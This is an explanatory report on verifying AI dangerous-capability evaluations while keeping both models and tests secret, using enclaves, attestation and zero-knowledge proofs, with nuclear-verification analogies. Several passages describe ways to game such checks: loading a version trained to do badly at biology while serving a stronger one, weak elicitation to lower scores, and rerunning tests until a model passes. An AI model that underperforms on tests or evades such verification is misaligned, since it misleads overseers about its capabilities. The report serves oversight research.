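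In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied how inspectors could monitor surplus weapons plutonium without learning military secrets. Mayhew (2021) gives a history of the project in *Verification Is Possible*. Inspectors had to confirm that a closed container held weapons plutonium, but the raw data from an ordinary measurement would have revealed classified details. The parties therefore settled on three yes-or-no questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed mass. Plutonium passed the second test if its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, according to *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001).

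A sealed instrument would take exact measurements and compare them with these thresholds. An information barrier made up of hardware, software and procedures would surround the instrument and let out only a green light for yes or a red light for no. MacArthur notes in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* that the instrument's design could be open to every party, because only the data inside it would be secret.

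The host country and the inspectors had opposite fears about this box. The host feared that it would leak secrets, and the inspectors feared that the host had rigged it to show green. Langner and colleagues describe several features meant to reassure both:

- In "open" mode, inspectors could measure unclassified plutonium and see all the data. In "secure" mode, for classified objects, they saw only the lights.
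- If anyone tried to open the box in secure mode, a separate device cut the power, which erased the measurements.
- The measuring equipment received no signal showing which mode was on, so nobody could program it to behave honestly only in open mode.

The parties never fully solved the problem of trusting the equipment. If the IAEA supplied the instrument, the host would examine it by undisclosed methods and might reject it without explanation, or keep it. If the host returned it, the IAEA would have to make sure nobody had tampered with it. The three parties agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the United States and Russia ended the initiative before they had done so. Scientists from the two countries kept working on a prototype, and their demonstration of it satisfied Russian security officials, but no country has used it for inspections. Mayhew mainly blames fading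 political will.

In AI testing, the developer is like the host and the evaluator is like the inspector. The evaluator also has to keep its test questions secret, because the developer could train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside testing has to protect both parties' privacy and that current methods protect evaluators' privacy less well than developers'.

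### Enclaves and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The technology is common. Phones, for example, use enclaves for biometric authentication and to protect cryptographic keys (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). The chip creates a key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops.

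Outsiders learn what an enclave is running through attestation, a signed statement by the hardware about the program and data inside. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key, and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the signatures of genuine chips. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the hashes. According to Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, a person who receives the signed statement makes three checks:

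1. The signature comes from a genuine chip.
2. The hashes match those of the software that the person expects.
3. The statement includes a random number that the person has just sent, so it isn't a copy of an old one.

A hash shows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. To know which program, people need the source code and a build process that always produces an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare hashes.

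Attestation also does not show whether the program is any good. Bicakci makes this point about software for scoring grant applications, and it applies equally to a dangerous-capability test, where the chip will sign a score even if weak elicitation has lowered it.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine these tools into a procedure for testing a secret model with a secret test:

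1. An enclave starts from a public software image. It creates an encryption key and publishes an attestation that covers both the image and the key.
2. The developer and the evaluator each check the attestation.
3. The developer encrypts the model's weights so that only this enclave can read them. The evaluator does the same with the test questions and the code that runs and grades the test.
4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, a closed compartment that keeps the model and the test code from interfering with the rest of the system.
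5. The enclave signs a single overall result together with hashes of the model and the test, publishes them in a public log, and shuts down.

The program can report whether the score is below a threshold instead of the score itself. In the hypothetical case, it could output "below 70" if the score is under 70 and "70 or above" otherwise. The score of 62 would exist only in encrypted memory and disappear when the enclave shut down, so even the developer need not learn it. The developer has to be sure that the program outputs nothing else, but it can't read the evaluator's secret code. The parties could solve this by putting the output rule in the public software image, where everyone can inspect it. Raising the threshold to 80 would then change the image's hash, and anyone who compared the two versions would notice.

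### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built an early demonstration on Amazon's cloud. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to fit in the enclave's memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The table compares speed and cost in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

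| Set-up | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, with enclave | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no enclave | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, the kind of chip on which developers normally run large models. The paper gives this cost as two separate factors. Using an enclave multiplied the cost of the ordinary processor by 2.2, and using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU multiplied it by 21.7. The product of the two is about 48. (The paper's conclusion gives only the 21.7 as the cost relative to a GPU, which understates the total.)

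Secrecy itself accounted for very little of this cost. The enclave ran only 10% slower than the same number of processor cores without an enclave. The rest of the factor of 2.2 arose because the enclave needed a machine that cost twice as much, and the factor of 21.7 arose because Amazon's enclaves could not use GPUs.

The prototype's running time was a bigger obstacle than its cost. OpenAI's Cyber Range has 15 scenarios with 16 attempts each. At a million tokens per attempt (an invented figure), the prototype would process 240 million tokens. This would cost about $14,000, which any frontier developer could afford, but it would take one machine about four years, even with a model far smaller than those at the frontier.

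### Pilots from 2024 to 2026

Newer GPUs can run enclaves themselves. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for this kind of shared computation, tried one in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset in place of their real secrets. The session took 28 minutes. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds, and the partners spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run. In March 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began working with OpenMined on confidential evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026).

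In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. Outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, inside an enclave on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts.

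Google did not want to show the evaluators all the code that runs its model. Trask and colleagues' technical report describes a way to handle this. The developer blacks out parts of the code, and the enclave confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can do the same with its grading methods. But Gemini depended on proprietary functions that would have been too hard to replace, so AVERI knowingly accepted that the evaluators could not inspect or restrict all of the code.

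In the pilot, Google owned the model and provided the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat it, which is less reassuring when the cloud company also owns the model. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Google did not control all of it, since Intel and NVIDIA supplied the processor and GPU, but AVERI still relied partly on Google to keep its prompts secret from Google. Isaac and colleagues wrote that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports.

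AVERI staff decrypted and graded the model's answers in the pilot, which did not try to hide the model's performance from the evaluator. Reading the answers is useful for checking a model's behaviour, but a developer that wanted to reveal only that its score was "below 70" would need automatic grading inside the enclave.

In January 2026, NVIDIA announced the Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat described as the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. The protection covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that NVIDIA's partners would begin to offer the system in the second half of the year. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, protected computing runs at up to 98% of normal speed. At that speed, a test that costs $100 on unprotected GPUs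 would cost about $102.

As recently as March 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See* called it impractical to run large models entirely inside enclaves, because of limited memory and slow performance. That objection held for the Amazon prototype but is much weaker for a protected rack. Models too large for one rack remain a problem, and Trask and colleagues name clusters of many machines as their next step.

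### Trust in the chip maker and the host

Every participant has to trust the chip's manufacturer, because someone who obtained its certification keys could create attestations for tests that never took place. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use them against one particular evaluator. This offers some reassurance when the developer is an ordinary customer of the chip maker, but less when a government that can pressure the manufacturer wants a particular result.

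Researchers have repeatedly defeated enclaves, and whoever physically controls the machine has the best opportunity to try. The machine's location therefore matters for the same reason it did in the Trilateral Initiative. In the developer's data centre, a broken enclave could expose the test questions or produce a false result. In the evaluator's building, it could expose the weights, which are worth far more. A data centre run by a third company that competes with neither would be better than either.

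Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' chips. Suppose that each of three types of enclave has a 5% chance of being breakable (an invented figure), independently of the others. An attacker would have to break all three to make them sign the same false result, and the chance that all three are breakable is about 1 in 8,000. But the weights and the questions would be in three places, so the chance of a leak from at least one place rises from 5% to 14%. A developer might accept this risk for a small model but probably not for its best one.

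Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Attestation is more convincing between a company and an evaluator, because the company also risks its reputation and contracts if caught tampering with the hardware.

### What a sealed test leaks and hides

If the enclave outputs only "below 70", it leaks the same 0.51 bits as an ordinary announcement. But anyone who can rerun the test with different thresholds can find the exact score in seven runs. The enclave can't prevent this, because Schnabl and colleagues have it start each session with empty memory. The parties have to limit the number of runs themselves, and they can count them in the public log because each run adds an entry.

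A developer might also repeat a test until its model happens to score below the threshold, or block the message if the result is bad. The parties can expose both by logging each run before it starts. A run without a result would then be as suspicious as a commitment that a developer refuses to open.

The company that hosts the enclave can learn some things about the model even if the enclave sends it no messages. An encrypted file is about as long as the original, so the company can estimate how many parameters the model has, which Anthropic's policy treats as confidential. It can also see how long the test took. OpenMined's 2024 team warned that in large clusters, the timing of traffic between GPUs could reveal more about a model's design. Adding meaningless data to the file would hide its true size, and a fixed running time would hide the duration, at some extra cost.

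A bare verdict also hides mistakes in the test. In the Amazon prototype, the model answered 51.4% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, or 57.4% when Schnabl and colleagues excluded answers their software could not read. Faulty formatting had lowered the score by six points. In the hypothetical case, the threshold is eight points above the score, so a slightly worse fault of this kind could let a dangerous model pass. Someone who saw only "below 70" would miss a fault that a reader of the transcripts would soon notice.

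Langner and colleagues had the same trouble with two early American versions of the plutonium instrument. Faults sometimes appeared only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available, and the engineers lost much time looking for the cause. They also lacked good reference samples, because any plutonium that closely resembled the secret objects was classified. AI evaluators can instead run open models with known scores through the same enclave and check the verdicts. This check would reveal a broken grader but not a failure that affects only the secret model.

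Attested hardware is best suited to automated tests. Many of the most informative tests can't run in an enclave, including Anthropic's biological weapons trial and its staff survey, because both depend on people.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

The signed result applies to one exact set of weights. If the developer trains the model further, even slightly, the hash changes and the result no longer covers it. A developer could also train a version to do badly at biology, load that version into the enclave, and use a stronger one elsewhere, in which case the result would be accurate only for the version tested.

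Schnabl and colleagues describe a way to link the replies of a model that the public can use to its test result. The developer also serves the model from an enclave, which first downloads the signed test result. When the developer loads the weights, the enclave computes their hash and shuts down if it doesn't match the one in the result. It then signs each reply together with the user's prompt, the model's hash and the test result, so a user who receives a dangerous answer can prove to a regulator which tested model produced it. Questioning the model can't establish this, because two versions may answer most questions alike. But serving every customer this way would require a system for managing cryptographic keys, which AI companies don't yet have, according to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*.

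Compression also creates a gap between the two models. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer test a compressed model and serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model came from the full one. Yet the full version of Llama scored 58.9% on the general-knowledge questions, 7.5 points more than the compressed version in the enclave, though part of the difference may be due to how much text each could take in. If a compressed model scored 62 on a dangerous-capability test, the full version might well be at the threshold. A safety test should therefore use the full model, and GPU enclaves make this possible.

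Outsiders receive no replies to check from a model that only the company's own staff use. The company could show that one internal model is "below 70" while a second, untested model does most of its research. Inspectors in the Trilateral Initiative would have faced a similar limit, because a green light confirmed what was in one container, not how much plutonium the country kept elsewhere. To find an undeclared model, a regulator would need other evidence, such as records of what the company's data centres were running or reports from employees.

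## Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results

Anyone who relies on an enclave's result must trust the chip's maker and the company that hosts the machine. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust either. The developer runs the test on its own computers and produces a file that shows anyone who checks it that a statement such as "this model scored below 70" is true, and reveals nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s, as Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) note in a paper on nuclear weapons inspections.

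Ordinary proofs usually reveal more than they have to. The obvious way to prove that 91 is not prime is to write 91 = 7 × 13, which also reveals the factors. A zero-knowledge proof would convince a listener that the factors exist without helping anyone find them.

### Two bags of marbles

*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) explains zero-knowledge proofs with marbles. Alice has two small bags and wants to convince Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without telling him the number.

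1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets.
2. Bob chooses nine of the pairs, counts the marbles, and checks that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts both buckets and accepts if the totals are equal.

Cryptographers require three properties of such a procedure:

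- Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. If the bags hold the same number, the final totals match.
- Soundness means that a false statement almost never passes. If the bags hold 62 and 74 marbles, the totals can match only if the last two buckets already differed by 12. Bob chooses at random which pair to leave uncounted, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 10. After six repetitions it is at most 1 in a million.
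- Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Suppose Alice's random numbers run from 1 to a million and Bob knows that a bag holds at most 99 marbles. If he counts 500,062 in a bucket, every number from 0 to 99 is still equally possible. Only a total very near either end of the range would tell him anything, and the chance of that is about 1 in 10,000.

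### Comparing warheads without measuring them

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to inspect nuclear warheads without ever measuring classified data. The instruments planned in the Trilateral Initiative would have measured such data and needed an information barrier to hide them.

Inspectors compare the object being inspected with a reference warhead they accept as genuine. High-energy neutrons pass through each object and strike a separate grid of detectors, whose counts would normally form an image of the weapon's design. In the 2012 version, the detectors start at random values from 0 to 7, with the same values in both grids. Each detector's count goes back to 0 after 7, so if a detector starts at 5 and the neutrons add 4, it shows 1. The inspector sees the 1 but can't tell what the neutrons added, because every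 starting value was equally likely.

When the inspector subtracts one grid from the other, the random values cancel. Two matching objects leave only statistical noise. In Glaser and colleagues' computer simulations, a clear difference appeared when the test object was missing 800 grams of plutonium or contained lead instead.

In a later version, which Glaser and Goldston (2015) presented at Los Alamos, the host secretly loads two detector arrays with a photographic "negative" of the reference object. A matching object fills in the negative and leaves a flat grey image (*ZKPs*, 2020). The inspector randomly chooses which array to use on which object. A false object has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round and a 1 in 32 chance of passing five.

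The protocol proves only that two objects match. Inspectors need some other way to know that the reference is a real warhead, and a proof about an AI model also depends on facts it does not establish. Glaser and colleagues also criticise the Trilateral Initiative's yes-or-no questions, because the host can work out from fixed thresholds exactly which diversions of material would go unnoticed. A published danger threshold has a similar weakness, since a developer knows that a model scoring 69 will not trigger it.

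Arms-control researchers have also begun to use digital zero-knowledge proofs. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype that tracks warheads under a treaty without revealing sensitive operational data.

### The statement to prove

Suppose the hypothetical dangerous-capability test has 99 questions worth one point each. The questions x₁ to x₉₉ are known to the verifier, along with a grading program g that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The developer has published a commitment c, made by applying a hash function H to the model's weights W and a random value r. It keeps W and r secret. If f(W, x) is the model's answer to question x, the developer has to prove this:

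There exist W and r such that c = H(W, r) and g(x₁, f(W, x₁)) + … + g(x₉₉, f(W, x₉₉)) < 70

The statement to be proved is that there exist weights that match this commitment and score below 70 on this test when graded by this program. Without the commitment, the statement would be true but worthless, because an untrained model also scores below 70. The statement must also specify the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts, because changing any of them can change the score.

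### From a model to a proof

The developer and the verifier go through five steps.

1. **Commit.** The developer publishes c before it sees the questions, so it can't adjust the model to suit them.
2. **Turn the model into arithmetic.** A language model mostly multiplies and adds. If a unit has inputs 2 and 3 and weights 4 and 5, two equations describe it: m₁ = 2 × 4 and m₂ = m₁ + 3 × 5, which makes m₂ = 23. These equations are called constraints. For functions that are awkward to write this way, the developer proves that each input and output appears together in a public table.
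3. **Prove each answer.** The developer runs the model on a question, commits to every intermediate value, and proves that the values satisfy all the constraints. A method called sumcheck makes this manageable. It reduces a claim about a sum of a billion terms to about 30 short rounds, each with a random challenge that a false claim is extremely unlikely to survive.
4. **Prove the count.** The developer proves that the grades add up to a secret total s, and that 69 − s is not negative. The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a huge prime, so −5 would appear as a number just below that prime. The developer therefore shows that 69 − s fits in seven binary digits. For a score of 62 it is 7, or 0000111. For a score of 74 it would be far too large to fit.
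5. **Verify.** The verifier checks the finished proof against the commitment, the questions and the grading program. If the developer derives the random challenges from a hash function, the proof is a single file that anyone can check later.

In the protocol from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor chooses what to measure and the range of acceptable results, the developer commits to the weights, and only then does the auditor choose the test data. The public statement includes the measured value, so a developer that wanted to hide a score of 62 would have to add the fourth step. The earlier system ZkAudit also makes the developer commit first. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the commitment covers the training data as well as the weights, and auditors can later request whatever evaluations they choose.

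These protocols protect the developer's model but not the evaluator's test. The developer has to see the questions to run the model on them, whereas an enclave can keep them secret from the developer. Having the developer commit to its model before seeing the questions protects the current result, but the developer could train its next model on them. An evaluator would therefore need new questions for every model, which is expensive for a good test of biological weapons knowledge. The public may not be able to see such questions, so the evaluator could publish a hash of them instead, but people would then have to trust the evaluator that the questions were good.

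### The first proofs of evaluations

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate the whole process on many kinds of model. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check without interacting with the prover.) Their software, ezkl, converts a model in a standard file format into constraints. The table gives the resources the proof requires for one run of each model, which for a language model means one token.

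| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 13 kB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 15 kB |
| LSTM, an older kind of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 0.10 seconds | 41 kB |
| Image generator (second half only) | 1,065,000 | 142 seconds | 0.42 seconds | 1.9 MB |
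| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 0.7 MB |

The prover does almost all the computation. For nanoGPT, proving a single token took 46 minutes and required a 219 GB file called a proving key, but anyone could verify the result in under three seconds. If each of the 99 answers in the hypothetical test were one token long, proving them one after another would take about 76 hours. nanoGPT is tens of thousands of times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter models that later systems handle. South and colleagues used ordinary processors and said that their system was too slow for frontier models.

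### Checking the model in use

South and colleagues also wanted users to be able to check that the model answering them is the one that passed the test. A user who receives a reply can challenge the provider to prove that the tested weights produce that reply to that prompt. If the provider can't supply a proof with the matching hash, it fails the challenge. The provider can answer users immediately and produce proofs later, so challenges don't slow the service.

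A small number of random challenges can check a large amount of traffic. If a provider used a different model for 5% of its replies, 100 random challenges would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one such reply. Each proof shows only that the provider holds the tested model and that this model can produce the reply, not that it did so at the time. That difference hardly matters if the challenges cover enough varied replies. The method must also allow for randomness in the model's answers and small rounding differences.

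Challenges, like an enclave's signed replies, don't help with a model that only the developer's staff use. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic on network cables inside data centres and committing to the records. Verifiers would then check random samples in isolated facilities or, if the technology matures, through zero-knowledge proofs. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose combining similar network observations with commitments to prove how a developer trained a model. Both proposals need trustworthy recording equipment in the developer's buildings, so they still require some of the trust in hardware that proofs were supposed to remove.

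### What a proof costs in 2026

Proofs now work for much larger models. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey with new measurements, lists the computing requirements of the main systems. One of them, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model correctly processed 2,048 tokens, or about 0.39 seconds per token. The proof is smaller than 200 kB, and proofs of this kind take milliseconds to seconds to verify.

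At 0.39 seconds per token, a question-and-answer test with 500,000 tokens would take about 54 hours to prove on one GPU. An agent test, in which the model works through long tasks with tools, might use 100 million tokens and would take about 450 days to prove.

The developer can shorten this by proving different answers on different machines. With 1,000 GPUs, proving the agent test would take about 11 hours. At $2 per GPU-hour (an invented price), the proof would cost about $22,000, or about $2.2 million for a model that needs 100 times as much computation per token. A frontier developer could afford that for an important test. The estimate is probably too low for this system, though, because agents work with long texts and part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

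Memory may be a harder limit than time. When Xia and colleagues tried another system, DeepProve, on a 7-billion-parameter model, it failed in every configuration. The related task of proving one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens needed more memory than a 40 GB GPU has, but finished on an 80 GB one. The prover has to account for every intermediate value, and together these take up far more space than the model.

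Proving is also slow because AI chips are built for rough arithmetic with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use exact arithmetic with numbers about 256 bits long. Xia and colleagues found that proving one layer of a model with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it normally. They also estimated that an adapted version of the code would take about 25 minutes to prove a full pass of a 7-billion-parameter model, nearly twice the time reported for a model almost twice as large.

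| System | Model | Seconds of proving per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 0.68 | Ordinary processors |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34 to 0.47 | Ordinary processors |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | 0.30 | Ordinary processors |
| zkLLMPoT (main operations only) | 13 billion parameters | 0.26 | One A100 GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 0.019 | One H100 GPU |

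These figures come from each system's developers, and Xia and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. The systems differ in hardware, security level, rounding and length of text. Some proofs cover the processing of a prompt, while others cover the generation of a whole answer.

The speed in the last row would make proofs cheaper to produce. At the 53 tokens per second that the company Attestable reported in August 2026, the 500,000-token test would take less than three hours on one GPU and the 100-million-token test about 22 days. But noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Attestable had not named its proof system or published an analysis of its security, and that outsiders could not rerun the benchmark. The system also handled at most 16,000 tokens of text at a time, which is short for an agent. A developer might accept an undisclosed proof system for internal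 checks, but a regulator should not, because a proof's value depends on outsiders being able to examine the method.

### Faster proofs that give up some certainty

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the prover's work from minutes to milliseconds by having the verifier check only a small part of each computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then picks a random path through the network, from the output back to the input, and checks the arithmetic at each step. In experiments with an image classifier and the language model Llama-2-7B, the method reliably detected the use of a model that behaved very differently from the promised one.

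The method suits a service that faces many checks and is penalized if it fails one. It suits secret models less well, because the provider has to show the verifier some intermediate values, which reveal information about the model. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol is not zero-knowledge and discuss ways to make it so.

A verifier could also save money by demanding full proofs for only some answers, but this is risky when a score is close to the threshold. Suppose five of the 99 reported answers are false, enough to turn a 74 into a 69. A verifier who checks ten random answers has a 42% chance of finding at least one false answer, and one who checks 45 has a 96% chance. Close results, which matter most, therefore need full proofs for nearly all answers.

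### What rivals learn from the proof

A zero-knowledge proof that a score is below 70 reveals no more about the score than that statement alone, but it can leak other information that a rival would value more.

To check a proof, the verifier has to know which computation it covers. In South and colleagues' system, this reveals the general type of model. Liang and colleagues treat the full architecture as public, including the number of layers and the kind of attention the model uses. A rival can work out the model's size from such details. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × L × d² parameters, where L is the number of layers and d is their width, so a model with 40 layers of width 5,120 has about 12.6 billion. The rival can then estimate what the model costs to run and, with scaling laws, roughly how much computation went into training it.

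A rival can use a score of 62 on a private test to judge how capable the model is in one field, and can use the architecture to build a similar model. Anthropic forbids its outside reviewers from revealing the model's architecture or size, so under its current rules a public proof of this kind would disclose more than a full review does.

A developer could hide some of a model's design by proving a larger computation than the model needs. South and colleagues suggest that future systems could conceal the number of layers this way. Padding a 60-layer model to look like one with 100 layers would add about two-thirds to the computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs whose size doesn't depend on the number of layers. This helps a little, because the size of the proof doesn't reveal that number, but the verifier still needs a description of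 the computation.

The developer could instead show the architecture to one trusted verifier under a confidentiality agreement. The public would then have to rely on that verifier's honesty, the same kind of trust that redacted reports already require.

The simplest way to publish a set of proofs also reveals the model's answers. Anyone could grade them and find the score of 62, and a rival could train a copy on them. In a test of weapons knowledge, the answers themselves might be dangerous. A further proof that covers only the total avoids these problems but takes more computation to produce.

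Hiding the answers also prevents outsiders from finding problems that don't show in the total. South and colleagues give the example of a facial recognition system with good overall accuracy that performs much better on white and male faces. A critic could discover this from the individual answers, but with only the total could do no more than confirm that the sum was right. A proof would also certify a total lowered by a grading fault, like the one in the Amazon enclave prototype.

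### A correct calculation and a safe model

South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation it covers. If the 99 questions test knowledge that anyone can find in a textbook, a proven score of 62 is weak evidence about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

Elicitation is a greater problem, because weak elicitation helps a developer that wants to prove a low score. The proof establishes only that the model scored low under the conditions in the statement. South and colleagues were mainly concerned with developers that exaggerate how well their models perform. A developer that wants a high score has every reason to find the best prompts and tools, and proving that score establishes that the model has the ability.

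Let S(W, e) be the score of a model with weights W under elicitation method e. The developer proves that S(W, e) < 70 for one particular e, but the public needs to know whether this holds for every e that an attacker could realistically use. No finite list of tests can settle that completely.

An independent evaluator could narrow the gap by choosing the methods after the developer has committed to the model. Proving the results of 50 methods, each with the 500,000-token test, would take one GPU almost four months at zkLLM's speed, or 50 GPUs a little over two days. But the evaluator can't choose good methods without experience of the model, so it would still need the kind of access METR has had.

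Some elicitation methods change the model's weights. For example, OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses. That version has its own commitment, so the developer would also have to prove that suitable training produced it from the original model. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At four minutes each, proving 1,000 steps would take almost three days on one GPU.

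The model in the proof may also differ slightly from the original. Most systems round the weights to whole numbers before generating a proof, and South and colleagues found that this could change outputs by a few percent when they sacrificed accuracy for speed. Rounding usually makes a model a little worse, which again favours a developer that wants to report a low score. The developer should therefore publish a comparison of the rounded and original models on other tests. Xia and colleagues also warn that a valid proof doesn't guarantee that a large model produced the results, even if the statement specifies a large architecture.

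Verifiers also have to trust the software. Xia and colleagues found a flaw in the adapted zkLLM research code, though not in the underlying mathematics: the code did not properly tie the proof to the values of the weights, so a check could succeed with the wrong weights. A regulator would therefore need independent experts to examine any proof software it used. Some proof systems, including ezkl, also depend on public parameters that many people generate together. Their proofs are secure as long as at least one of those people destroyed the secret values they used.

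### Tests that depend on people or experiments

A program can grade multiple-choice answers, but many dangerous-capability evaluations need an expert to judge a plan or a laboratory to try a procedure. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) call such an outside source of answers an oracle. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, they prove that no zero-knowledge method can verify every computation that uses an oracle. This holds even if the verifier may take much longer than the original computation and may learn part of the secret, as long as it can't recover the whole.

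A secret drug illustrates their reasoning. A company claims to have a molecule that passes all 40 of a set of laboratory tests. In a simplified model, each molecule has a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the other tests, so only about one molecule in a trillion passes all 40. A partner can't tell whether the company's claim is true without having the molecule tested, but to do that, the partner must send its structure to the laboratory and therefore has to know the secret.

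The theorem rules out a single method that works for all such checks, but a particular check might still have its own method, since real experiments have more structure than coin tosses. A developer still can't assume that a proof system built for arithmetic will work for human or laboratory evidence.

Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way around the problem, which is to have the oracle sign each answer cryptographically. A developer can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine signed answers and that they support its conclusion. In the hypothetical case, experts could read the model's 99 answers and sign a grade for each. The developer would then prove that every graded answer came from the committed model, that every signature was valid, and that the total was below 70. The public would see neither the answers nor the exact score. In an agent test, whoever runs the simulated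 network could sign the network's responses in the same way.

The public would have to trust the signers to give honest grades and to keep their signing keys safe. The signers would also see the secret material and, like any reviewer, could leak it.

Anthropic could have used this method in its trial of biological weapons planning. Graders would have signed a score for each participant's plan, and Anthropic could have proved that Claude Opus 4's result was below the trial's threshold without publishing the exact figure. Outsiders would have been certain that the arithmetic was correct. But unless the proven statement included the margin of error, they would not have known that it extended past the threshold. They also would not have known whether the participants had enough time and skill to represent a real attacker. To judge that, someone would still have had to read the trial's design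 and question the people who ran it.
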